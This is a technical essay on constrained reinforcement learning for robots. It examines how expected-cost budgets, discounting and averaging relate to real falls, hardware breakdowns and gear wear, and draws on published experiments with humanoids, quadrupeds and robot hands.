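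Their remedy applies the limit at every point in the run. The damage so far plus the damage still to come, both in expectation given everything the robot has observed, must stay within the original budget. After a report of rocks, the rover has to take tunnel B. After a report of smooth ground, it may take A, though it will still hit rocks one time in five. In the original two-action example, the counting policy always follows this rule, but the die-rolling policy breaks it as soon as the robot moves left once, because that move does one unit of damage and the expected future damage is still five.

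### Limits on each path, and the case for averages

Haviv preferred sample-path limits, which Ross and Varadarajan had already studied in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). In that paper, a policy meets the constraint if its time-average cost stays below a given value with probability one. This constraint rules out squandering after a lottery win, however unlikely the win.

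A time average over an endless run does not measure the damage in an episode, because a thousand contact steps in the first hour add nothing to an average over unlimited time. That is also why memory matters less here than in the two-action example. Ross and Varadarajan show that if every state can be reached from every other, and at least one policy meets the constraint, some stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best return. A robot that can break beyond repair does not meet the first condition, but their later *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extends the result to finite problems without it. Neither result limits the number of scratches in a single shift.

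Sample-path limits can also be impossible to satisfy, as in Haviv's own example, where half of all paths enter the branch with 20% bad states under any policy. Ho and colleagues similarly consider worst-case limits too conservative when a robot can't be sure what state it is in.

Chong and colleagues partly defend judging the plan from its start. They prove, under standard optimality conditions, that the original policy remains optimal at every state it can reach if the limit there is adjusted for what the other branches use. At y, the adjusted limit is 5% instead of 12.5%. On this view, Bellman's principle survives in a modified form, and the person at y is keeping to a plan that made sense as a whole. Chong and colleagues doubt that this defence would satisfy Haviv, and suggest separate expected limits on the consequences that a decision controls. The choice at y would then not depend on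 the unlucky branch.

The defence is strongest when the same party bears the damage from many runs. If an operator sent out 1,000 of the simplified rovers, about 500 would enter tunnel A after a report of rocks and about 500 after a report of smooth ground. Damage would average about 5 per rover, as budgeted, and the fleet would earn about 2,000 more than if every rover had taken tunnel B. An operator with a single rover and a report of rocks faces an expected damage of 8, with no smooth-ground runs to bring the average down.

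## Falls of walking robots

If the unsafe event for a walking robot is a fall that ends the run, it happens at most once per episode, so an expected cost budget can work as a limit on the probability of falling. This is the most favourable case for the budget, but it depends on the discount factor and the cost designers assign to a fall.

### When the average is a probability

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, study processes with error states, such as a chemical plant hot enough to explode or a robot inside an obstacle. Reaching an error state ends the run and costs 1, and everything else costs 0. The total cost C is therefore 1 if the run ends in an error and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of an error, then

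$$\mathbb{E}[C]=1\cdot p+0\cdot(1-p)=p .$$

If C is 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, E[C] ≤ 0.01 and P(fall) ≤ 0.01 are the same constraint. Markov's inequality, which was very loose for the workshop robot, holds with equality here at a = 1.

The other ways of interpreting a limit also give limits on p. The CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is p/0.05 as long as p is at most 5%, so a CVaR limit of 0.2 is again a 1% limit on falls. An almost-sure limit below 1 requires p to be 0. The robot also doesn't need to keep count of its damage, as the gripper in the two-action example did, because it hasn't fallen if it is still walking.

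A budget of 0.01 still allows many falls over a robot's working life. In 1,000 independent episodes, a robot that uses the whole budget falls ten times on average, and the number will usually lie between 4 and 17. The chance of no falls at all is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. There is an even chance that the first fall comes within the first 69 runs.

The budget still averages over situations, so a policy that never falls elsewhere can fall on every staircase and stay within budget if only one run in a hundred includes a staircase. Geibel and Wysotzki guard against part of this by limiting the risk from each starting state separately. They tested this on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where a move goes astray with probability 0.21. The policy computed without regard to risk had an average value of 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the policy with the least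 risk. But the first policy exceeded the risk limit of 0.13 from two starting squares, which an average over all starting squares could have hidden. Their algorithm gradually increases the weight on reward until the risk from some starting state crosses the limit, and in this test it produced a policy between those two.

### Late falls under discounting

Discounting breaks the equality between expected cost and the probability of falling. A fall at step t costs γ^t instead of 1, so with γ = 0.99 a robot that is certain to fall at step 700 has an expected cost of 0.0009, less than a tenth of the budget. A certain fall fits a budget of 0.01 whenever

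$$0.99^t\le 0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99}\approx 458.2 .$$

Any fall after step 458 therefore fits the budget. At 50 steps a second, a common rate for walking controllers, step 458 comes about 9 seconds into the run.

If a policy's falls all happen at the same step t, the budget allows it to fall with probability up to 0.01/γ^t, capped at 1.

| Step of the fall | Time at 50 steps a second | Allowed with γ = 0.99 | Allowed with γ = 0.999 |
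|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2 s | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 4 s | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 6 s | 20% | 1.4% |
| 400 | 8 s | 56% | 1.5% |
| 700 | 14 s | 100% | 2.0% |

Real robots fall at different steps. Suppose a robot has the same small chance h of falling at every step. Its expected discounted cost is h/(1 − γ(1 − h)), which reaches the budget of 0.01 at h ≈ 0.0001 when γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, this robot has a 9.6% chance of falling, nearly ten times what the budget seems to allow.

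*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) also uses a two-legged robot falling over as its example of an unsafe event. It shows that a discounted budget limits a weighted average of the probabilities of falling within h steps, taken over all horizons h, with weight (1 − γ)γ^h on each. With γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to a robot that has a 1% chance of being switched off after every step. The chance that the run is still going at step t is 0.99^t, so the discounted cost is the probability that the robot falls before it is switched off. Such runs last about 100 steps on average, or two seconds, so a robot can meet the budget and still have no chance of staying upright for a minute.

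Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They still learn with it, because their algorithm can oscillate when reward and risk have different discount factors, but they keep a second, undiscounted estimate to judge whether the policy is within the limit. On the small grid, this method produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk.

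A designer who has to discount can also tighten the budget. Any fall within T steps adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost, so a budget of δγ^T keeps the probability of such a fall at or below δ. For δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this budget is 0.0037 with γ = 0.999, which a learner might be able to meet. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.0000004, which would allow a fall at the first step only once in 2.3 million runs. Raising γ is much more practical than tightening the budget that far. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a humanoid under chance constraints, similarly finds that its cumulative constraint guarantees the chance constraint exactly at γ = 1, and that the gap shrinks linearly as γ approaches 1.

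### The price of a fall

When a fall ends the episode, the fall's cost is at most 1, however much damage it does. If the same cost also counts steps of contact, as in Safety Gym, a robot that harmlessly brushes its hand along a wall for 30 steps has a cost of 30. A policy that falls in every run then looks thirty times as safe as one that brushes the wall in every run. The learner can even reduce its cost by falling at the first touch of the wall, which avoids the other 29 steps of contact and lowers the cost from 30 to 1 or 2, depending on whether the fall counts separately.

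Designers could let the episode continue after a fall and assign a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends on the ground. In a 1,000-step episode, a fall at step 100 would then add 900 to the total, while an identical fall at step 900 would add 100. They could instead assign a fixed cost to each fall. At 1,000 per fall, a budget of 25 allows falls in 2.5% of runs if nothing else adds cost, but the same budget also covers wall contact, so one fall counts as much as 1,000 steps of brushing a wall. Using two separate costs avoids having to decide how many steps of contact equal one fall. A CMDP can limit contact to an average of 25 steps per run and falls to 1% of runs, so reducing one doesn't allow more of the other.

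Ending the run also changes the total reward. On Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, an agent that reaches an error state loses the chance of a reward at the goal, which discourages errors even without a cost. In their other problem, a controller regulates the flow from a tank into a distillation column, and ending the run encourages violations. The reward is minus the squared deviation from the ideal flow, so it is never positive, and a violation stops any further penalties. Only the limit on risk discourages the controller from violating the constraints early. A walking robot whose penalties for energy use outweighed its reward for progress would likewise get a higher total reward by falling over at the start.

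A fall need not end the episode for a robot that can get up again. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots via Force-Guided Learning*, Hou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with two wheeled legs and no arms to stand up from many postures, and tested it on real terrain. They also use a CMDP, but their budgets limit the simulated forces that help the robot up during training, not its falls. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), a single policy with terrain perception both softens the fall and makes the robot stand up afterwards.

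If a robot can fall several times in a run, the expected cost is the mean number of falls per run. A budget of 0.01 still keeps the probability of any fall at or below 1%, by Markov's inequality, but it is stricter than a 1% chance constraint. For example, a robot that falls three times in one of every 200 runs, and not at all in the others, would satisfy the chance constraint but exceed the budget, because it averages 0.015 falls per run.

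### What a fall does to the hardware

A probability of falling is useful to an owner only if the owner also has some idea of what a fall does. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that survives most of its falls. It weighs 16 kg, stands 0.85 m tall and has no arms. Most structural parts are aluminium, the gearboxes are steel, and many of the cables run through the hollow centres of the joints, where movement is less likely to tear them. The parts cost about $10,000.

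Liao and colleagues recorded 38 falls outdoors while they tested and debugged the robot: 15 on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone brick and 3 on a running track. After most falls they had the robot running again within 3 to 5 seconds. The only hardware damage they report is two failures, which they blame on loose screws and glue. If both failures happened in these falls, about 5% of the falls caused damage, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 18%. Most of the falls were on grass or dirt, which may do less damage to a robot than a factory floor would.

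Larger robots fall harder. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the PM01, a 42 kg life-size humanoid. Without protection, it suffered severe failures after only one or two dynamic falls, such as sideways slips, including cracked housings, broken circuit boards and jammed actuators (the motor units that drive the joints). They report in their methods section that the robot typically failed within the first three trials and needed repairs before testing could continue.

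They then covered the robot with padding that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. In a standard test that drops a 5 kg weight from 1 m, a 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The padded PM01 fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage or loss of function. Some of the team work for EngineAI, a robotics company, so an independent test would be welcome.

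If the probability of a fall is 1% per run, the Berkeley robot would break down about once in 1,900 runs. The unprotected PM01, which breaks down once every one or two falls, would do so once in 100 to 200 runs. Repairs to large humanoids can also be expensive. In 2024, Liao and colleagues listed prices for two adult-sized robots, $90,000 for Unitree's H1 and $250,000 for Agility's Digit.

Accidents in the news show that a fall can do serious damage, but we can't estimate these rates from them without knowing how many other falls did no harm. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and erupted in sparks.

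### Learning to fall

How a robot falls also matters. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to protect itself when it falls. They call the G1 full-scale, although Liao and colleagues class it as mid-scale, at 35 kg. A small neural network monitors the robot's joints and orientation while the usual controller walks. When the network predicts an unavoidable fall, a second policy takes over to land the robot with as little damage as possible.

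Meng and colleagues trained both parts in simulation, where they made the robot fall with pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and changes to its physical properties, alone or in combination. The reward for the protective policy penalises contact forces, forces inside the joints and torques above the motors' ratings. The head and hands are expensive and fragile, so contact on them counts 1,000 times as much as the same contact on a shank or shoulder. The policy learned to brace with its elbows, turn its hands away from the ground and lower its pelvis so that the lower body lands first.

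In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy cut the average peak contact force by 68.3% and the average peak joint torque by 78.4%, compared with letting the walking controller continue until impact. The share of falls that hit a protected part fell from 99% to 0.7%. These figures come from the simulator, although in the abstract they directly follow the statement that the team validated SafeFall on a real G1. A simpler baseline, which switches the joints to passive damping when a fall begins, achieves some of the improvement, and SafeFall reduces peak contact force by 59% compared with that baseline.

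On the real robot, the team measured peak impulse, which combines the force of the impact with its duration. It was 367.1 newton-seconds with damping and 286.1 with SafeFall, a reduction of 22.1%. This supports the claim that the protective movements transfer to hardware, but the reduction is smaller than the headline figures, which measure something different. It also doesn't show how many more falls the robot would survive.

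The damage also depends on how the fall begins. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares falls caused by pushes while standing, pushes while walking and broken actuators, and finds that each distributes damage differently over the body. Its policy learns to fall into a triangular posture.

### Fewer falls or less damage

A policy that falls more often can do less damage overall. Suppose that one policy walks slowly and goes stiff when it falls, while another walks faster and lands like SafeFall. With invented but plausible numbers:

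| Policy | Falls per 1,000 runs | Falls that break something | Breakdowns per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, stiff | 5 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| Fast, protective | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

The slow policy stays within a budget of 0.01 falls per run but exceeds a budget of 0.002 breakdowns per run, while the opposite is true of the fast policy.

This conflict could easily arise in practice. Meng and colleagues expect their system to let researchers try more aggressive control strategies, which would probably mean more falls. The protective policy could also cause falls by taking over when the robot would have recovered. In simulation, the predictor raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states. At 50 states a second, that would be one every 33 seconds if the false alarms were evenly spread. They probably aren't, because the simulated walks all include disturbances and ordinary walking is easier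 to classify. On the real robot, gentle pushes never triggered the protective policy, but the team does not say how many pushes it tried.

Measuring average damage instead of counting falls would favour the protective policy, but it brings back the original problem with averages. Suppose a part breaks at 5,000 newtons. Under one policy, the robot hits the ground with 1,300 newtons in every fall, and under another, with 500 newtons in nine falls out of ten and 8,500 in the tenth. Both average 1,300 newtons, but the first policy never breaks the part and the second breaks it in one fall out of ten. SafeFall's results vary enough for this to matter, since its peak contact force averages 1,279 newtons with a standard deviation of 1,008, so some falls are far harder than the average.

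A better cost for an owner is 1 if the run ends in a breakdown and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted expected budget then limits the probability of a breakdown, and an impact counts only if it breaks something. The breaking point is hard to know, however. Even with SafeFall, the highest joint torque averages 2.47 times the motor's rating, which Meng and colleagues consider acceptable because motors typically tolerate short peaks of three to five times their rating. The breaking point can also change. Wang and colleagues dropped single unprotected joints from 1 m, and the joints consistently failed after about twenty drops, which suggests that earlier impacts had weakened them.

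### How many clean runs are enough

Because each run either ends in a fall or doesn't, an owner can test a claimed fall probability with simple statistics. If the true probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a fall is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

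By the rule of three, a robot needs about 300 runs without a fall (299 by the exact formula) to support a claim that its probability of falling in a run is at most 0.01. For 0.001, it needs about 3,000. If it falls once, the bound of 0.01 requires 473 runs in total, and if it falls twice, 628.

To have a 50% chance of completing 300 runs without a fall, a policy needs a true fall probability of about 0.23%, less than a quarter of the budget. A policy that uses the whole budget, as reward-maximising policies often do, is therefore very likely to fail the test.

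The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Somebody who restarts the count after every fall will eventually see 300 clean runs in a row from almost any robot. With a 1% chance of a fall in each run, this takes about 1,940 runs on average. If engineers change the policy after a fall, however, they do need to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. A robot that learns on hardware, as some quadrupeds have, presents the same problem because its policy changes between runs.

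The runs must also be independent and resemble the robot's future work. Liao and colleagues' robot walked 364 m around the Berkeley campus in ten minutes. If it didn't fall, that is one successful ten-minute run, and the upper bound on the probability of falling in such a run is 95%. Dividing the walk into thirty 20-second runs would lower the bound to about 10% per run, but only if those runs were independent, and they shared the same robot, route and weather.

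The same rule applies to damage when each fall counts as a trial. Thirty falls of the padded PM01 without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a fall breaks it. At one fall per hundred runs, thirty natural falls would take about 3,000 runs. Wang and colleagues instead caused falls deliberately, by cutting the power, making the robot slip and putting obstacles in its way.

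Combining the two kinds of test saves a lot of time. If 300 runs without a fall bound the fall probability at 1%, and 30 harmless falls bound the chance of a breakdown per fall at 10%, the probability of a breakdown per run is at most 0.1%. Showing this directly would take 3,000 runs without a breakdown. The combined result has lower confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are only guaranteed to hold 90% of the time. The deliberate falls must also be at least as hard on the robot as the natural ones. Pushing it over on a flat floor would not be enough for a robot that has to use stairs. Meng and colleagues say the most severe damage often occurs on stairs, where their own protective policy is not reliable.

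## Wear and overload of motors and gears

Every stride or grasp loads a robot's motors and gears and does a little damage that remains after the episode ends, so even a robot that never falls wears out. An expected budget suits wear better than it suits most other kinds of damage, because a single machine accumulates the wear from thousands of episodes. But the budget has to limit the damage rather than the load, because damage can grow much faster than load.

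### Records from learning on hardware

*ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced two low-cost robots for learning directly on hardware: a three-fingered hand with nine motors and a four-legged robot with twelve. The paper gives approximate figures for 12 months of use at two sites, including time when the robots were still being developed.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | 9,000 | 5,000 |
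| Motors bought | 150 | 40 |
| Motors broken | 19 | 10 |
| Training hours per broken motor | 474 | 500 |

A year has only 8,760 hours, so site A must have run several robots at once and added up their hours. With nine to twelve motors per robot, one broken motor every 500 hours or so means a motor ran for roughly 4,300 to 6,000 hours per failure. Ahn and colleagues consider the finished design much more reliable. Most of its maintenance is tightening screws, which they think come loose because of vibration from repeated collisions.

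The Open Ant, a 1.2 kg robot with four legs and eight motors, broke in more varied ways. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports holes worn in the feet, a hip cover that fractured under the stress of walking, leg housings that cracked from accumulated stress, and worn plastic gears. A leg also broke during one of the 80-minute learning runs, possibly because a missing screw had changed how the load was distributed. The team repaired it within ten minutes. They attribute the break to different learning algorithms in two captions, so it can't count as evidence against either.

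In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024) ran a robot with soft fingers for 7.25 days before its first hardware failure. The robot's task, adapted from ROBEL, was to turn a knob, and it made 125,402 sweeping motions of about five seconds each. Then one finger failed at a hinge and pushed itself out of its housing. The motors survived, and the repair needed only a new finger and some reassembly.

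Chin and colleagues distinguish gradual changes in a robot, such as material degradation, from sudden ones, such as damage to a mechanism. None of these records shows how much each kind contributes to the failure rate. ROBEL's 29 broken motors could each have worn out slowly or broken in a single bad episode. Recording each motor's age at failure would help, because motors that wear out under similar use fail at similar ages, while accidents can break a motor at any age.

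### Miner's rule

Miner's rule is a standard way to add up damage from repeated loads. If a part goes through n_i cycles at load level i, and would fail after N_i cycles at that level alone, its damage is

$$D=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i},$$

and engineers expect it to fail when D is near 1.

Suppose that a gear would last 10 million cycles at its ordinary load but only 80,000 at five times that load. In one episode, it goes through 990 ordinary cycles and 10 heavy ones. The damage is

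$$\frac{990}{10{,}000{,}000}+\frac{10}{80{,}000}=0.000099+0.000125=0.000224 .$$

The ten heavy cycles do more damage than the other 990 together. The gear would last about 4,460 such episodes, compared with 10,000 if all 1,000 cycles were at the ordinary load.

In the example, damage per cycle is assumed to grow with the cube of the load. More generally, Basquin's law gives the number of cycles to failure at load L as N = aL^(−b), where a and b depend on the material, so damage per cycle is proportional to L^b. If 1% of cycles are at five times the ordinary load, the average load rises by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 · 5 = 1.04, while damage rises by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 · 5^b.

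| Exponent b | Rise in average load | Rise in damage | Episodes until D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 9,615 |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | 8,065 |
| 3 | 4% | 124% | 4,464 |
| 5 | 4% | 3,124% | 310 |

A budget on average load would hardly register the heavy cycles. It also gives no useful upper limit on damage unless something else caps the load. If no load exceeds L_max, then L^b is at most L · L_max^(b−1), and taking means gives

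$$\mathbb{E}[L^b]\ \le\ L_{\max}^{\,b-1}\,\mathbb{E}[L].$$

If damage grows with the cube of load (b = 3) and the average load is 1.04 times the ordinary load, a cap of five times the ordinary load allows up to 26 times the ordinary damage. Lowering the cap to twice the ordinary load reduces that maximum to about 4.2 times.

A better approach is to use the damage itself as the cost, so that each cycle adds 1/N, with N taken at that cycle's load. A designer who wants the gear to last 10,000 episodes would then set the expected budget to 0.0001 per episode. But a working robot's load rises and falls irregularly, so engineers first have to divide the load record into cycles. The usual method, rainflow counting, works on the load history, so a learner may not know the damage until the episode is over. A CMDP can add all the damage to the cost at the last step, but after 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99,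 discounting would shrink it to about 0.00004 of its size.

### Steady wear and rare breakage

There is a good case for an expected budget when the cost is damage. Suppose that each episode does 0.0001 of damage on average, with a standard deviation of the same size, and that episodes are independent. After 5,000 episodes, the total averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Episodes with more and less damage average out on the same gear, so its owner can predict that it will last about 10,000 episodes, give or take a few hundred. Limiting each episode separately would add little and might rule out an occasional heavy lift that the gear could easily withstand.

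A second robot has the same mean damage, but its policy does no damage at all in most episodes and destroys the robot in one out of 10,000. Its expected cost is also 0.0001 per episode. The probability that it has broken after n episodes is

$$1-0.9999^{\,n},$$

which is 39% for n = 5,000.

| Episodes | Steady wear: life used | Rare breakage: chance of having broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
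| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 20,000 | worn out | 86% |

The first robot's gear wears steadily, while the second's has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking in each episode. Both robots last 10,000 episodes on average, and the second has a 37% chance of outlasting the first. Replacing the first robot's gear after 8,000 episodes would prevent almost every failure. The same schedule would not help the second robot, because a new gear is as likely to break in the next episode as an old one.

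The difference depends on how much damage a single episode can do. Let D now be the damage from one episode, μ its mean, and M the most it can be. Since D² is never more than M · D, the variance of D is at most Mμ. Over an expected lifetime of 1/μ independent episodes, the variance of the total damage is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot M\mu = M .$$

If no episode can use more than 1% of the gear's life, the total damage at the end of the expected lifetime has a standard deviation of at most 10% of the gear's life, however the damage varies below that cap. For the second robot the cap M is 1, so the standard deviation can be as large as the gear's whole life. Even a loose limit on each episode, such as this 1% cap, which is 100 times the average damage, therefore makes an expected budget on wear much more useful.

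### Damage that outlasts the episode

The budget starts afresh each episode but the gear doesn't. A policy that meets a budget of 0.0001 when the gear is new may do more damage once its teeth are rough. Suppose that the mean damage per episode is 0.0001 · (1 + D), where D is the accumulated damage, so that a nearly worn-out gear wears twice as fast as a new one. The gear then lasts about

$$\int_0^1\frac{dD}{0.0001\,(1+D)}=10{,}000\,\ln 2\approx 6{,}900$$

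episodes instead of 10,000. The surroundings can change too. On the Open Ant, repeated walking produced fine dust from the wooden floor, which altered the friction under the robot's feet.

Designers could make the policy gentler as the gear ages by carrying an estimate of D from one episode to the next and including it in the state. This differs from Sauté RL, which tracks the remaining budget within an episode, because the estimate of D should be reset only when somebody replaces the gear.

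Discounting can hide wear that comes late in an episode. Suppose a robot works at a constant load for 1,000 steps, and a new policy doubles the load in the second half. If damage grows with the cube of the load, the second half does eight times as much damage as before, and the whole episode does 4.5 times as much. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted cost rises by less than 5%.

Miner's rule can miss a sudden overload. For the gear in the example, the formula predicts failure in a single cycle only at about 215 times the ordinary load, since 215³ is about 10 million. A real tooth would strip at a much smaller load. The power law describes fatigue, the slow growth of damage under repeated loads, and doesn't apply to loads that exceed the strength of the part. Those loads need a separate limit on peak torque at every step, because no number of gentle episodes can offset a stripped tooth.

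Heat builds up during a run and drains away afterwards. The cheaper version of the Open Ant needs an estimated 0.54 newton-metres at each knee when two legs carry the robot, but its motors are rated for 0.28. Heating in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, so the windings heat about 3.7 times as much as they would at the rated torque. Lupu and colleagues tested the motors by placing a heavy load on the robot and commanding the stalled joints to keep pushing. One knee motor on the cheaper version reached its limit of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes.

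To prevent overheating, it makes sense to limit average squared torque over several minutes of the same run. Averaging across runs does not help, because a motor that stayed cool yesterday can still overheat today. Lupu and colleagues gave the main version of the robot larger motors than it would otherwise need, so that the motors could tolerate random exploration. They also reduced the initial period of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 for one algorithm, partly to avoid damage.

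### Torque and speed limits on legged robots

Most controllers for legged robots learn in simulation, where they can't damage real gears, but their designers still want them to stay within the limits of real motors. Traditionally, designers subtract penalties from the reward for high torque, high joint speed and other unwanted behaviour. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, note that a controller often needs more than ten reward terms and that tuning them can take several months.

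Kim and colleagues keep three reward terms and express the rest as more than ten constraints in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A limit on joint angle or torque has a physical meaning, and engineers can copy it from the robot's description file, whereas they have to find a penalty weight by trial and error. Kim and colleagues trained controllers this way for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, changing only one reward coefficient between them.

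Their algorithm builds on Interior-point Policy Optimization, which adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint. If J_r is the expected reward, J_k the expected value of cost k and d_k its limit, the learner maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k \log\big(d_k-J_k(\pi)\big),$$

where η is a positive number that controls the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls steeply as an expected cost approaches its limit, which pushes the policy back. An untrained policy may start above the limit, where the logarithm doesn't exist, so the algorithm adapts each threshold to the current policy's performance and guides the policy towards the limit from there.

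The barrier applies to J_k, an average. A manufacturer's torque limit applies at every instant, but in a CMDP it becomes a limit on an expected cost, such as the discounted number of steps above the rated torque. A policy can satisfy this limit while occasionally exceeding the rating, and if each such step costs 1, a torque 1% above the rating costs as much as one five times the rating. Kim and colleagues say their main interest is making controllers easier to design. They don't present their constraints as protection during learning, and they say safe exploration is unimportant in simulation.

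*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits the joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and force on each foot of a small two-legged robot. It expresses each constraint as the value minus its limit, and counts the constraint as violated when the difference is above zero. Negative differences must not reduce the cumulative cost, or periods of low load could offset an overload.

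*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) agrees that limits in physical units are easier to interpret and tune, but argues that methods like that of Kim and colleagues need a separate value function for each constraint and can become unstable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues had tried to avoid separate value functions by using a single network to estimate all the costs, and they report negligible extra computation.

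It instead favours Constraints as Terminations, which gives each violation a chance of ending the episode, so that the learner loses future reward. If a violation ends the episode with probability 5% and the robot would otherwise expect another 200 units of reward, the violation reduces its expected reward by 10 units. The robot will still overload a motor if doing so gains more than 10 units. The method therefore penalises violations without setting a budget for them.

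Some violations should be penalized much more heavily than others. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates events a robot must always avoid, such as hitting something with a part other than its feet, from those it may tolerate briefly, such as exceeding a speed limit. The same distinction applies to gears and motors. Running a joint slightly too fast for a second adds a little wear, but a torque that strips a gear tooth disables the robot.

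Real robots can still exceed their limits often after constrained training. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested a policy trained with Constraints as Terminations on a real Unitree H1 humanoid and counted 10.04 violations per second. They then added a filter between the policy and the motors. At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find a command close to the policy's that respects limits on torque, joint position and joint speed and avoids collisions between the robot's own parts.

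On the real robot, the filter reduced violations by 92%, to 0.80 per second. That is still about 2,900 per hour, although this count doesn't measure how far the robot exceeded each limit or how much wear resulted. In simulation, the filter eliminated all violations. Its guarantee assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution and that model errors stay small. Muraccioli and colleagues think that delays in estimating external forces when a foot hits the ground probably contributed to the remaining joint-speed violations.

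Ahn and colleagues set the strictest standard for violations in ROBEL, which counts how often joints come close to the ends of their range or exceed speed and current limits. It averages the counts over episodes and treats a task as solved only when the average is zero, so no test episode may contain a violation. Two learning algorithms rotated an object with the robot hand, but with significant violations.

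### Learning to make parts last

Instead of limiting torque or speed, a learner can try to extend the life of a part directly. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) did this for tools held by a robot arm. The two tasks were pushing a 2 kg cylinder to a target and opening a door by pressing down its handle and pulling. After each simulated episode, they calculated the stress throughout the tool, divided the stress history into cycles with rainflow counting and used Miner's rule to estimate the life of each small element. They took the shortest of these as the life of the tool and gave the policy a bonus for a longer life if it had completed the task.

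In simulation, the tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long in the pushing task as under a policy trained only to finish the job, and 4.61 and 6.49 times as long in the door task. Wu and colleagues then printed two of the tools in plastic, added notches to make them fail sooner, and used them on a real arm until they broke or the test reached its limit. On average over three trials in the door task, one tool lasted 824 openings instead of 522, and the other lasted more than 1,900 instead of 611. The first tool lasted 1.57 times as long, compared with 6.49 times in simulation. The second had not broken when its test ended, so the test shows only that it lasted more than three times as long.

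A policy that minimised torque at the end of the arm did much worse on some tools because it chose contact points that needed little torque but concentrated stress in weak parts of the tool. A torque budget would have the same weakness, since it protects the tool only to the extent that torque at the arm reflects stress inside the tool.

Averaging also causes a problem with the bonus. Wu and colleagues estimate the tool's remaining life as 1/D − 1, the number of further episodes like the last one that it could survive. Suppose one policy does 0.001 of damage in every episode. A second does 0.0004 in half of its episodes and 0.01 in the other half, always at the same weak point.

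| Policy | Average estimated remaining life | Average damage per episode | Actual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 999 episodes | 0.001 | 1,000 episodes |
| Uneven | 1,299 episodes | 0.0052 | about 190 episodes |

The uneven policy would earn the larger average bonus if both completed the task equally often, even though its tool would break about five times sooner. A bonus based on −D would rank them correctly. The original bonus's wrong ranking doesn't undermine the tests on the real arm, because in those tests the team counted uses until the tools broke.

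Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, keep a running total of wear on the shaft of a simulated motor. They use this total to predict the shaft's remaining life at each step, and penalise the learner when the prediction differs from a target. At full input the shaft fails after about 3.4 seconds, and the learned controller extends this to roughly the 9-second target. The predicted life is part of the state, so the controller can respond to past wear.

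In this model, wear is proportional to shaft speed, so a limit on average speed would control it exactly. The shaft turns through the same total angle before it fails, whether that takes 3.4 seconds or 9, so the controller makes it last longer only by turning it more slowly. For an owner who cares about the number of jobs completed, damage per job is a better measure than hours until failure.

Other methods adapt to wear without limiting it. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) train a network to estimate each joint's remaining strength from the last ten steps of commands and observations. The policy uses these estimates to rely less on weak joints. In simulation on flat ground, it earned an average return of 52.1 on a two-legged Cassie robot with degraded joints, compared with 16.9 for a policy trained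 with the same kinds of degradation but without the estimates.

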